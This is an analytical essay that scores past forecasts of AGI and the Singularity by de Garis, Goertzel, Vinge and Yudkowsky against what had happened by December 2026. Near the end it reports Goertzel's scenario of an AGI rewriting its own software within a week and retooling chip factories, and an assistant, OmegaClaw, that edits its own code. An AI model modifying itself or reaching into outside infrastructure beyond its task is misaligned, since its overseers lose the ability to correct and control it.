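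The phrase "a trillion trillion times more intelligent" is also unclear, since intelligence has no unit that can be multiplied this way. On some problems, even that much extra computing helps very little. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that checks every line of play needs about 35 times more computing to look one move further ahead. With 10²⁴ times more computing, it could look only 15 or 16 moves further. Better methods would gain more from the extra computing, but the improvement would then depend on the methods as well as the number of atoms.

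De Garis went further in 2001 by bringing in quantum computers. He argued that a quantum computer with *N* bits can do 2ᴺ things at once, and with *N* at 10⁴⁰ he concluded that his own numbers were "astronomically too small". This is a common mistake. A quantum computer can represent all 2ᴺ possibilities at once, but a measurement gives only one result, and the huge speed-ups apply only to certain kinds of problem.

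AI has reached its present level without molecular robots or a theory of how brains produce intelligence, so the step de Garis thought would delay everyone until at least the 2020s turned out to be unnecessary. But like Vinge, he was right that people would train such systems instead of designing every part, and he expected that they would not understand the result. He had the general idea by the early 1990s, although his method relied on random changes, while modern training calculates how to adjust each connection.

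### Why the war comes late in the century

De Garis expected people to divide into Cosmists, who would want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would kill to prevent it because artilects might exterminate humanity. A third group, which he called Cyborgs or Cyborgists, would want to become artilects by adding to their own brains. He thought the Terrans would treat this group as enemies too.

De Garis's date for the war depends on his date for artilects. The Terrans have to strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would certainly lose. But they won't have enough support until ordinary people can see machines catching up with them. He therefore expects the war shortly before artilects are ready.

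He got the number of deaths from a separate extrapolation. His graph in the 2008 paper shows a million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second, and billions in a war in the late 21st century. The arithmetic is sound, since deaths rose 50- to 100-fold in the 130 years to 1945, and a similar rise over the next 130 years would give 2.5 to 10 billion. But three wars are very few points for a trend, and no war since 1945 has come close to the death toll on the trend line.

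The forecast also depends on machines improving slowly. De Garis described decades in which household robots get a little smarter each year, the public becomes uneasy, political parties form, and sabotage and assassinations follow. If machines went from human level to far beyond it in a few days, as in Vinge's hard take-off, there would be no time to raise an army. De Garis mentioned this possibility as one of the things Terrans would fear, but it would make his war much less likely.

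### What has come due

De Garis's predictions about artilects and the war can't be graded yet. He also gave earlier dates for intermediate developments, and most of those dates have passed.

In 2001 de Garis estimated that brain building would be worth about a trillion dollars a year in 20 years. In the essay from that February he predicted spending of "hundreds of trillions of dollars a year" within 10 to 20 years, which is more than the world economy produces. Neither forecast had come true by 2021. He also thought it highly likely that artificial brains would by then be cleaning people's homes, looking after their children and talking with them. He was partly right, since robot vacuum cleaners and voice assistants were common in 2021, but robots were not looking after children.

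De Garis expected the public debate too early. In 2001 he expected intellectuals to be arguing vigorously about artilects well before 2010, and bet that the subject would be "on everyone's mind" within a few years. Specialists did argue about it, including critics of Vinge and Yudkowsky. By 2012 he was telling Danaylov that the issue should be mainstream by 2014, with help from two Hollywood films. One was *Robopocalypse*, which Steven Spielberg shelved in January 2013. The public did not commonly debate whether to build superhuman machines until the 2020s.

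Several of his dates are still open:

- **Molecular robots by 2020 to 2030.** He has four years left, and nobody is close to building the kind he described.
- **A world government, likely by mid-century.** He expected the Terrans to seize control of it.
- **The artilect war between 2050 and 2100.** The 2012 profile repeats this range.
- **Artilects possible by 2100.** This is the last of his deadlines.

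The 1989 range runs until 2039, so it is also still open. Its more modest prediction, computers with millions of artificial neurons, came true long ago, since the CAM-Brain Machine had room for 75 million. The other prediction could easily come true as well if an artilect only has to be a highly intelligent machine that can improve itself, as he wrote at the time. In that case, the dates he gave before he had built anything would be more accurate than his later ones, because in 2001 he ruled out artilects for at least 30 years. The 2001 forecast would also be wrong if a machine met his later definition before 2031.

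## Goertzel's claim that ten years of effort would be enough

In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) called de Garis's brain-building project fascinating but saw no clear plan for getting real intelligence out of its hardware. He thought his own team had such a plan and lacked only money. Over the next two decades he gave several dates for AGI and the Singularity, nearly all conditional on funding.

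### Webmind's dates

Goertzel and five co-founders started Webmind in 1997 to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. The company had 130 staff at its peak, about 45 of whom worked on the program, the Webmind AI Engine. The engine was a large network of small programs called agents, which looked for patterns in data and in each other and could create new agents. Some specialised in reasoning, others in language, learning, or feelings and goals. Goertzel expected intelligence to emerge from their interactions.

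In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, an essay written a week after Webmind Inc. closed, Goertzel (2001) admitted that the work had taken longer than he first projected, but he didn't give the original projection. The surviving dates come from the company's last weeks and the month after. When the company announced that it would almost certainly go bankrupt, it said that its engine would show "true human-level intelligence" when complete, and that completion was scheduled for mid-2002. In *Digital Intuition*, a manuscript from March 2001, Goertzel expected an intelligent conversational program in one to three years and a version that improved its own code one to three years later. His April article gave a third set of dates, which assumed immediate new funding.

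| Stated in | Milestone | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy notice | Complete engine with human-level intelligence | Mid-2002 |
| March 2001 | Program that holds intelligent conversations | 2002 to 2004 |
| March 2001 | Version that improves its own code | 2003 to 2007 |
| April 2001 | First version, less intelligent than people overall | Late 2002 to early 2003 |
| April 2001 | Version that competes with people overall | About 2005 |
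| April 2001 | Version dramatically smarter than people | A few years later |

Goertzel called the March estimates "very gutsy claims" and compared them to earlier unfulfilled claims in AI. He wasn't very careful with them, since the "1-3 years" for the conversational program becomes "1-4 years" a few paragraphs later.

The engine was in poor shape for a program supposedly close to human-level intelligence. By Goertzel's own account, it had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. The team had tried to make it learn language by finding patterns in text, but this didn't work well, so they turned to grammatical rules written by linguists. They then decided that the program would have to learn like a baby, by interacting with people in a simple simulated world, but they hadn't got this working either.

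Goertzel still described the engine as three-quarters finished. He compared his team to engineers who ran out of money when their rocket needed only its nosecone. In his story, an investor points out that the rocket doesn't fly. The objection was fair, because "three-quarters finished" can only have meant three-quarters of the software, and nobody could know how well the engine would learn until somebody taught it.

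The company closed at the start of April 2001, so it missed the mid-2002 date. Members of the core team kept working without pay as the Real AI Institute, convinced that they had come too close to stop. At the end of the month, Goertzel told a mailing list in *How to help create a singularity* (2001) that 15 to 30 people could turn the engine into a real AI in one to three years. He never got a full-time team of that size to finish it, so the estimate was never tested.

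### "If we really, really try"

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", with the condition "if we really, really try". That would put the singularity in 2016 if the effort started immediately. The condition doesn't specify how much effort would be enough, or whether "we" meant his own team, AI researchers or everybody.

In a talk published early the next year, Goertzel (2007) proposed 2020 for powerful AGI, provided funders made a concerted effort, which he said they were not making. He joked that 2020 had "a nice ring to it" and that he was picking it "not quite out of a hat". He thought his own project could succeed in five years, by about 2012, if it had enough money and everything went right. He expected copying the workings of the brain to take until around 2040, because neuroscientists didn't yet understand higher-level thinking. Designing a mind without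 a map of the brain could be much faster, he said, but was riskier because the designs might fail.

That October he told Nason (2007), in *Ben Goertzel*, that a Singularity by about 2015 was "not an absurdity" and that one by 2020 "should be patently achievable" with a concerted focus. Something with a 5% chance is not an absurdity, so the absence of a Singularity in 2015 hardly counts against him. "Patently achievable" is a much stronger claim, but it still depends on the effort being made.

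At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Goertzel recalled the ten-year talk and said that he now had just seven years left, according to The New Atlantis (2009), which reported on the event live. He may have been joking, but listeners could reasonably have taken 2016 as his deadline. However, his original claim was about ten years of effort, and he ended the 2009 talk by asking for money and C++ programmers. If serious work hadn't started, he still had ten years to go.

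In a 2010 essay on the ten-year claim, Goertzel presented the date as a goal rather than a prediction, comparing it to an athlete's goals and to the Manhattan Project. An athlete who believes she can win may train harder, so confidence can help even when the odds are poor. That is a good reason for a team to adopt an ambitious date, but it gives outsiders no reason to expect AGI by then. The Manhattan Project is a worse comparison because nobody had a theory of how to build a mind that was as well tested as the physics behind the bomb. Physicists already knew that uranium atoms could split and release energy before the United States spent about $2 billion building the bomb.

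Goertzel also had a reason to hurry. In 2010 an anonymous reader told him he was glad the project lacked money, because nobody knew how to make such a machine safe. Goertzel replied that humanity faced many clearer dangers. He suspected that some other technology would ruin the human race first unless a benevolent "AGI Nanny" helped people watch over themselves. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument for his 2010 target, with nanotechnology as the danger.

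### From virtual pets to artificial scientists

In *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010), Goertzel wrote that he sincerely believed he had "a recipe for creating a human-level thinking machine". He had been refining the design since about 1996, first at Webmind, then at his next company, Novamente, and from 2008 in the open-source project OpenCog. He called the OpenCog version CogPrime.

As he explained it to Nason, the Novamente design had three main methods:

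- **Probabilistic logic** draws conclusions from uncertain information.
- **Program evolution** generates small programs for a task and builds new ones from those that do best.
- **Attention allocation** decides which pieces of knowledge and which procedures deserve the computer's time.

Goertzel thought each method could produce a thinking machine in principle, but would need exponentially more computing as problems got harder. He proposed that the methods pass parts of a problem to one another. Suppose a task takes 12 steps, with ten choices at each step. A program that tries every combination has to check 10¹², or a trillion. If another method can split the task into four independent parts of three steps each, the search needs only 4 × 10³, or 4,000. But finding the right way to split a problem is often the hardest part of solving it, and only a working system could show whether Goertzel's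 methods would do this for each other.

Goertzel planned to teach the system in a virtual world, which was cheaper than building a robot. In early 2007 Novamente's program controlled a figure in a world made with video-game software, where it was learning to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists. He hoped that millions of people in online worlds would eventually help to teach it. The subtitle of his 2009 talk gives the expected order as virtual pets, robot children and artificial bioscientists. An artificial scientist could then read computer science books and learn to improve itself.

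OpenCog published a roadmap for 2009 to 2011 with two phases. By the end of Phase 1, a figure in a virtual world would hold simple conversations about its surroundings. In one example, a person hides a ball under a cup before Bob arrives, and the system has to explain that it can't tell which cup Bob would choose because he didn't see where the ball went. By the end of Phase 2, the system would use coloured blocks to act out two people playing catch. The aim was to do such things reliably, with roughly the common sense of a young child, and not just in rehearsed demonstrations. According to the roadmap, OpenCog already had all the ingredients and needed only to extend, tune and integrate them, although it couldn't yet produce any language.

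These were good milestones, because an outsider could check them within three years. OpenCog missed them. In October 2010 Goertzel was still looking for money to create a virtual toddler. Goertzel and Yu's later *From here to AGI* described AGI designs of this type as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". A longer roadmap on the OpenCog website gave 2019 to 2021 for "Full-On Human Level AGI", and OpenCog missed that too.

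### Thirty-three people and $25 million

Goertzel set out what he needed in October 2010. He wanted about ten AI programmers, five more to make the software run efficiently across many machines, five for robotics, five for the virtual world, and eight for testing, management and support:

33 people × $130,000 a year ≈ $4.3 million a year

Including hardware and an office, he rounded this up to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. Moving the work abroad and hiring more people there could bring the total down to $10 million. He bet that the team could build an "AGI toddler" in five years, though it might take three, or seven to eight.

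Goertzel had much less than that. Novamente had worked on the design in its spare time since 2001, while supporting itself by consulting on data mining, biology and language software. By early 2007, three people were working on the design full time. In 2010 he expected funding for a handful of people for two years and some help from graduate students at Xiamen University, where de Garis had been trying to build his China-Brain.

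Goertzel estimated that Novamente's system was about 40% complete in early 2007. In October 2010 he put the CogPrime design at "maybe 40%" complete. He warned that the figure depended on how you measured it, and the design may have grown since 2007. He also said the team had mostly built the parts its customers needed, which weren't the best ones for AGI. Still, the apparent lack of progress over more than three years is what one would expect if the project was as short of money as he said.

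Webmind is harder to explain this way, because the group working on its AI grew to about 45 people, more than the 33 he was now asking for. Goertzel regarded that work as useful prototyping that had taught him, among other things, what not to do. A lot of research is like that, but in 2001 he had called the same prototype three-quarters of a thinking machine.

His estimate of the work had also risen. In April 2001 he wanted at most 30 people for three years, or 90 person-years, to finish a real AI. In 2010 he wanted 33 people for five years, or 165 person-years, to build an AI with a toddler's abilities. He thought that getting from there to the level of a prizewinning scientist might not take "a hell of a lot longer", but he gave no figure.

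Goertzel argued that every part of CogPrime was very likely to work roughly as expected, and that if the parts worked, the whole should reach human level. The trouble is that many likely successes can add up to an unlikely one. If a design had ten essential parts, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that they all worked would be:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A team can replace a part that fails, so the project's real chances could be better than calculated. But each replacement takes time, so the calculation is stronger evidence against the five-year estimate than against the design.

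Goertzel had spoken to people who could afford the $25 million. Many were interested but not confident enough to pay. He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration impressive enough to make funders take AGI seriously, but admitted that it was hard to see how to build one without their money.

### Whether anyone really tried

The 2006 claim would be false if people really, really tried for ten years and no Singularity followed, but Goertzel never defined what counted as trying that hard. The 2010 version is much easier to test, since it specifies a staff, a budget and a result. It would be false if someone funded the team for eight years and it didn't produce an AI with a toddler's abilities.

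Before 2016, nobody gave Goertzel's project the $25 million he had asked for, so it didn't meet his condition in time for the date he had implied at the Singularity Summit. It came closer in December 2017, when SingularityNET, a company he had founded, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. But the company was also building an online marketplace for AI services, so not all the money went to AGI. If the sale counts as the start of the five years, they ended in December 2022. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on a rewritten version of the OpenCog software, still describes practical work on CogPrime as under way and reports no toddler-level AGI.

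If "we" means everyone working on AI, the condition was met much more clearly. Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build AGI, in 2014. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in December 2015, and although most of that never arrived, the company still received several times what Goertzel had wanted. Ten years later, in December 2025, there had been no Singularity. A defender of the claim could count from 2019 instead, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and the ten years would then end in 2029.

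Goertzel does fairly well on this broader reading. About ten years of serious spending took AI from recognising pictures and playing games to proving theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. He was right that concentrated effort could achieve a great deal in a decade and that engineers wouldn't have to wait for a map of the brain. But the companies spent their money on other approaches, so this doesn't test CogPrime.

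They trained huge neural networks, mostly by having them predict text. This is close to the approach to language that Webmind had tried and given up. Its engineers could not have made it work with the computers and data of 1999, so giving up was sensible. But the episode shows how hard it is to tell a bad idea from a good one that needs far more computing power. Language models now easily answer written questions like the one about Bob and the cups, and they learned to do so without a virtual childhood or the combination of methods that Goertzel considered essential.

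### His explanation for the delay

In July 2020 Goertzel still thought the main obstacles to AGI were too little funding and unsuitable computing infrastructure, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020). He believed Google and the Microsoft-backed OpenAI, which had plenty of funding and computing infrastructure, were wasting their resources on "intellectual dead ends".

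A lack of funding does explain why so much of CogPrime remained unbuilt, but it isn't evidence that the design would have worked. Goertzel himself had been sceptical of this excuse for other people's projects, telling Nason in 2007 that most earlier AGI projects had failed "for purely conceptual reasons, not because of insufficient hardware or lack of funding". He thought Novamente was different because "we got the AGI design right", and knew of nobody else who had. A sceptic could say that every founder of those earlier projects also believed their design was right.

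The complaint about infrastructure fits badly with what he wrote in 2010, when he thought his recipe would work with the computers then available. He may have meant in 2020 that the machines were of the wrong kind, since the industry was building chips that suit neural networks, and not that they were too slow. For the method that succeeded, though, the computers of 2010 were certainly too slow. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2010 could perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ a second:

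3 × 10²³ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁵) = 1.2 × 10⁸ seconds, or almost four years

A project with $5 million a year could not have paid for four years on the world's fastest computer, and GPT-3 was well short of AGI. CogPrime would have had to be vastly more efficient than the neural networks that overtook it. Goertzel believed it was. In 2023 his collaborators still said that the design "applies perfectly well" to their new software, though they acknowledged it might change a great deal once they tried it.

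## Goertzel's dates from 2026 to 2030

On the last day of a conference on human-level AI in Prague in August 2018, several speakers named dates for its arrival. Goertzel said it would "occur on December 8, 2026, which will be my 60th birthday", and that he would delay it until then to have a great party. As of 6 December 2026, that date is two days away.

Goertzel was mostly joking, as the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* describes the round as "almost entirely for fun". Another speaker answered "between 20 and 2,000 years". Goertzel also gave a serious answer at the same conference, that "we are less than ten years from creating human-level AI", or by August 2028. He thought researchers already had the core algorithms and only needed to connect them differently.

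### Eight years of dates

In July 2020 Goertzel gave a much wider range for AGI of five to twenty years, according to Mind Matters. He thought his company was "fairly likely" to build it in five to seven years if its TrueAGI project got "reasonable funding". By July 2023 his range was three to seven years, according to SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2023).

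His best-known forecast comes from his closing remarks at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City on 1 March 2024. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reports that he called it "quite plausible" that people would reach human-level AGI in three to eight years. He thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible. Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* also links 2027 to superintelligence in its headline, but that was his earliest date for human-level AGI. The article quotes him saying that radically superhuman AGI could follow human-level AGI "within a few years".

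Late in 2024, Goertzel expected AGI in three to five years and wouldn't rule out one or two, according to TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*. In 2025, in Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, he took Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 and added "plus or minus 2 or 3 years". In 2026, he told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that 2029 was still a good estimate, though AGI might come in 2027 or slip to 2032.

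These dates vary much less than the ones he gave in the 2000s. Since 2018 his expected date has moved from before August 2028 to 2029, which is a small delay unless he originally meant much less than ten years.

### What the birthday date requires

Goertzel popularised the term "AGI" by editing a book with that title in 2005, although the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. In *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he told Koetsier that it means machines with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day". He told Info-Tech Research Group that it means generalising roughly as well as people can, including making leaps beyond what one has been taught. He rejected a looser definition, which he attributed to Sam Altman of OpenAI, that would count any system able to do 95% of human jobs. A system could be trained for every one of those jobs and still be unable to handle something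 new.

The birthday date will be met only if, by the end of 8 December, a single system can handle unfamiliar problems of nearly every kind as well as a clever person does. Several systems with different strengths wouldn't be enough. The AGI Society, a research association that Goertzel leads, draws this distinction in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which examines OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from a stronger internal model, so it isn't evidence of what Astra can do.

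Judges could test the system after 8 December if its developers had finished it by then. But researchers don't agree on a test, and the AGI Society lists more than a dozen proposals. Goertzel's own is the Robot Student Test, which no robot has passed. The robot must enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree.

On 3 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered Astra to be AGI. If he is right, AGI arrived three months before the day Goertzel had jokingly predicted.

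The best evidence for Brockman's view is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The model has to work out the goal and the rules for itself, which is close to what Goertzel means by generalising. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and up to 99.9% when the testing software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person.

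But ARC Prize, which runs the test, doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh points out in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the test covers only one part of human intelligence. Astra also did much worse on some other tests, such as AutomationBench, where it scored 41.4%. Measured against Goertzel's definition, there is strong evidence that Astra can handle one kind of new problem, but nobody has shown that it can handle the other kinds.

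### Why 2029

At the 2024 summit Goertzel gave three reasons for his dates: Kurzweil's projections, the rapid improvement of large language models (LLMs), and his own Hyperon software.

In 2005 Kurzweil forecast that an ordinary computer's hardware would match the human brain by 2029, and he assumed that software would catch up. Goertzel thinks software follows because better computers let researchers try more ideas, and the successes attract money for further experiments. Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known in 2005 how hard people would try. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's curves already reflected how readily people invest in a technology once it has proved itself.

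That may explain why computing power grows so smoothly, but not when the software will be ready. One of Goertzel's own examples suggests it could be late. In 2025 he said speech recognition had only just begun to work really well, about five years later than Kurzweil expected. The same delay would put AGI in 2034, two years after the latest date Goertzel allows.

Shapira said Goertzel's old ten-year claim looked "a decade early". Goertzel says this is because humanity started really trying only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Ten years from then is late 2032.

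He credits LLMs with speeding up research. One morning in 2025, he said, he used them to write about ten test programs before breakfast, each of which would once have taken half a day. He put the speed-up at 20 to 50 times. But that applies only to prototyping. If prototyping is half of a researcher's work, doing it 50 times faster speeds up the whole by:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/50) ≈ 1.96

He also thinks LLMs can store knowledge for an AGI or help it decide what to pay attention to. In 2024 he guessed that transformers, the neural networks behind LLMs, might make up 20% of the final design.

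He wants other methods to supply what he says LLMs lack:

- **Memory.** They are poor at remembering past events and at keeping track of a long task.
- **Grounding.** They don't check their reasoning against the world, which is partly why they make things up.
- **Creativity.** They recombine what they were trained on "in a shallow way".
- **Continual learning.** Developers train a model and then freeze it, because further training tends to erase what it learned before. People learn while they work.

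To solve the last problem, Goertzel's team is trying to replace backpropagation, the standard training method, with predictive coding, which lets each artificial neuron learn independently, so a system could keep updating itself. He said in 2025 that nobody had yet made it work on a huge scale.

Some of his criticisms have held up poorly. In 2024 he told Koetsier that LLMs weren't good at the reliable multi-step reasoning needed for a high-quality original scientific paper. Two years later, AI systems were proving theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Goertzel correctly points out that such systems often combine an LLM with a program that checks proofs. But the checker only rejects bad proofs, so another part of the system has to produce the good ones, and it is hard to call that shallow recombination.

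Goertzel was more clearly right about memory, as Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 shows. But preserving Astra's earlier reasoning was a fairly simple fix, not the new architecture he thinks AGI needs.

The evidence is also mixed on Goertzel's view that AGI needs symbolic reasoning. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was delighted that Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games it was playing, since he, like Goertzel, had argued for years that AI needed something of the kind. But Goertzel expected engineers to connect a logic system to the LLM, and Astra seems to have produced the symbols itself. Marcus cautions that outsiders don't know much about how Astra works.

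### Novella's objection

Six days after the summit talk, the neurologist Steven Novella replied in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) that he thought AGI was more like 20 to 30 years away, or 2044 to 2054. He described himself as a non-expert who follows AI closely.

Novella said that exponential growth in one technology doesn't make it a general rule. Airliners, for instance, had not become faster in 50 years. He also thought that Goertzel's first two reasons were the same, because the progress of LLMs was another example of Kurzweil's exponential growth.

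The airliners are a good counterexample to a general law, but they don't show whether AI will stall, and so far it hasn't. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected too much, by a small margin. Novella's other point is only partly right, because LLMs are evidence about software, which Kurzweil's hardware curve leaves out.

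Novella took Hyperon more seriously because it combines specialised parts, as the brain also seems to. But nobody knew whether many narrow systems linked together would form a general one or "just be a bunch of narrow AIs working in parallel".

Goertzel's best answer so far is OmegaClaw, an AI assistant that combines an LLM with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code. He told Shapira that it showed far more capability than he thought he had put in, but admitted that this was a subjective impression and didn't necessarily show up on benchmarks. The program sometimes disabled itself with a bad change, so the team now has it try changes on a copy first. None of this shows that the parts together can produce general intelligence, so Novella's objection to Hyperon still stands. Progress since 2024 has made Goertzel's dates look more reasonable, but it came mostly from the companies whose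 approach he rejects.

Novella also called it "a pretty damning admission" when Goertzel said that he "could be wrong" and that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits. That seems harsh, since forecasters ought to say how they might be wrong. Goertzel's remark would have been more useful if he had said how likely he thought this was.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Goertzel expects superintelligence soon after AGI. At the 2024 summit he loosely defined superintelligence as an AI with the cognitive and computing power of all human civilisation. In 2020 he estimated that going from human-level to superhuman AGI would take less than three years. By 2026 he expected AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, and "way superhuman" one or two years after that. He thinks Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity is much too late.

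In Goertzel's account, a human-level AGI would first rewrite its own software to use its hardware ten to a hundred times more efficiently. Over another year or two, it would adjust chip factories to achieve roughly another hundredfold improvement. He thinks the first stage might take only a week if the AGI weren't cautious about modifying its own mind.

The software gain is less dramatic than it sounds. If algorithms already become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the same gains at today's pace would take:

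tenfold: log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

hundredfold: log 100 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.6 years

A tenfold gain in a year would therefore be only slightly faster than today's progress, while a hundredfold gain in six months would be about five times as fast as today's. But greater efficiency mainly brings Vinge's weak superhumanity, and Goertzel's figures don't cover how long a better kind of mind would take. Novella adds that hardware and the supply of training data could hold it back.

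### What Goertzel has to gain

Goertzel heads the token-funded SingularityNET, and in 2026 he planned to raise money for a new project, OpenBGI. He therefore has a financial interest in people believing that AGI is close, that OpenAI hasn't already built it, and that LLMs alone won't be enough. His forecast fits those interests well. In 2020 he mentioned his date and his need for funding in the same sentence.

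SingularityNET also helped run a poll at the Prague conference in which 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years. The other organiser, GoodAI, was also building AGI. People who attend a conference on human-level AI are more likely than most people to think it is near.

This is a better reason to doubt Goertzel's claims about his own project than to dismiss the 2029 date, which Kurzweil published twelve years before SingularityNET existed. When Shapira asked whether he would speed up everyone's AI research, Goertzel said yes, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway". He has been similarly confident in his own designs since Webmind.

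### When the dates expire

| Stated | Forecast for human-level AI | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018, joking | His 60th birthday | 8 December 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
| August 2018 | Less than ten years | None given | August 2028 |
| July 2020 | 5 to 20 years | July 2025 | July 2040 |
| July 2020, if funded | 5 to 7 years | July 2025 | July 2027 |
| July 2023 | 3 to 7 years | July 2026 | July 2030 |
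| March 2024 | 3 to 8 years, probably 2029 or 2030 | March 2027 | March 2032 |
| Late 2024 | 3 to 5 years | Late 2027 | Late 2029 |
| 2025 | 2029, plus or minus 2 or 3 years | 2026 or 2027 | End of 2031 or 2032 |
| 2026 | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 2027 | End of 2032 |

None of these dates has passed yet. After the birthday, the next deadline is July 2027, for the forecast that depended on funding. That forecast will be hard to judge because Goertzel didn't say how much money would be "reasonable". The range he gave in 2023 ends in July 2030, and the years he described in 2024 as most likely end in December 2030. If he meant plus or minus two years in his 2025 forecast, it expires at the end of 2031.

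Goertzel's forecasts could also be wrong because AGI came too early. If Astra was AGI in September 2026, it arrived within the range he gave in 2023 but six months before the start of the range he gave in March 2024.

In 2020, Goertzel predicted that deep neural networks would "run out of steam fairly soon" and that this would set off a shift towards AGI. The shift happened, but deep neural networks drove it, and they are still the basis of the leading systems more than six years later.

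## What the forecasts have in common and where they differ

The four men predicted dates for different events, so the table lists each event with its date. The horizon is the number of years from when the forecast was made to the predicted date.

| Forecaster and year | Event and date | Horizon | Kind of statement | Basis | Result by December 2026 | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis, 1989 | Artilects, 2009–2039 | 20–50 | Window | Expected progress in brain-like computers | Open | Moved to after 2031 or 2041 |
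| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, 2005–2030 | 12–37 | Window | Hardware trend | Open | Same dates, with conditions added |
| De Garis, 1993 | Brain with a billion neurons, 2001 | 8 | Target date | Own project | Missed | Moved to about 2005, then dropped for a smaller brain |
| Yudkowsky, January 2000 | Singularity, 2010 | 10 | Target date | Race against nanotechnology | Missed | Moved to 2008 |
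| Yudkowsky, by May 2001 | Singularity, 2021 | About 20 | Single year | Hardware trend | Missed | Rejected the method in 2008 |
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | Singularity, 2005–2020 | 4–19 | Window, 90% | Own project and judgement | Missed | Disowned |
| De Garis, 2001 | Artilects, after 2031 or 2041 but possible by 2100 | 30–99 | Window | Physical limits and Moore's law | Open | Repeated as "this century" |
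| Goertzel, 2006 | Singularity, 2016 | 10 | Conditional forecast | A big enough effort | No singularity, condition disputed | Moved to 2020, then later |
| Goertzel, 2024 | Human-level AGI, 2027–2032 | 3–8 | Window | Kurzweil's hardware trend, language models, own software | Open | 2029 repeated in 2026 |

### How fast the dates moved

A ten-year slip is much worse if it happens in two years than in twenty, so it helps to divide each slip by the time between the two statements:

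slip per year = (new date − old date) ÷ (years between the statements)

At a rate of 0 the date stays where it was. At a rate of 1 the event is always the same number of years away, and a negative rate means that the date moved earlier. Goertzel put the singularity in 2016 when he spoke in 2006, and by 2026 he was expecting AGI in about 2029:

(2029 − 2016) ÷ (2026 − 2006) = 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65

| Forecaster | Earlier statement | Later statement | Slip per year |
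|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, latest date | 1993: 2030 | 2018: 2030 | 0 ÷ 25 = 0 |
| Yudkowsky, hardware calculation | September 1998: 2035 | May 2001: 2021 | −14 ÷ 2.7 ≈ −5.2 |
| Yudkowsky, expected date | January 2001: 2008 | February 2024: about 2029 | 21 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.9 |
| De Garis, billion-neuron brain | 1993: 2001 | 2001: about 2005 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 |
| De Garis, latest date for artilects | 1989: 2039 | 2001: 2100 | 61 ÷ 12 ≈ 5.1 |
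| Goertzel | 2006: 2016 | 2026: 2029 | 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 |

Goertzel's rate is slightly too low because his first forecast was for a singularity and his latest is for AGI. He now expects machines far beyond human ability one and a half to three years after AGI. Adding that gap raises his rate to between 0.7 and 0.8.

Nearly all of the slip in Goertzel's forecast happened before 2018. In August of that year he expected human-level AI in less than ten years, and in 2006 he had said ten, so his date slipped by about one year per year. Since 2018 it has moved by about one year in eight. A defender could say that the forecast never slipped, because Goertzel said it would take ten years of real effort and thinks that effort began only in 2022. Read that way, the forecast survives, but it couldn't have told anyone in 2006 which year to expect.

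Even a forecaster who learns from experience could reasonably have a rate of 1 if they had no idea when the missing discovery would come. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of ten years has an even chance of lasting another ten, however long it has already lasted, so the best estimate of when it will decay is always ten years ahead. Goertzel can't easily use this defence, because he said he already had the recipe, and someone following a recipe should get closer to finishing it.

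Yudkowsky's date quickly moved earlier at first, but over the longer period it moved later, at a faster rate than Goertzel's. The comparison is rough because Yudkowsky was forecasting the Singularity in 2001 and guessing how long humanity had left in 2024, and he refused to name a date for most of the years between.

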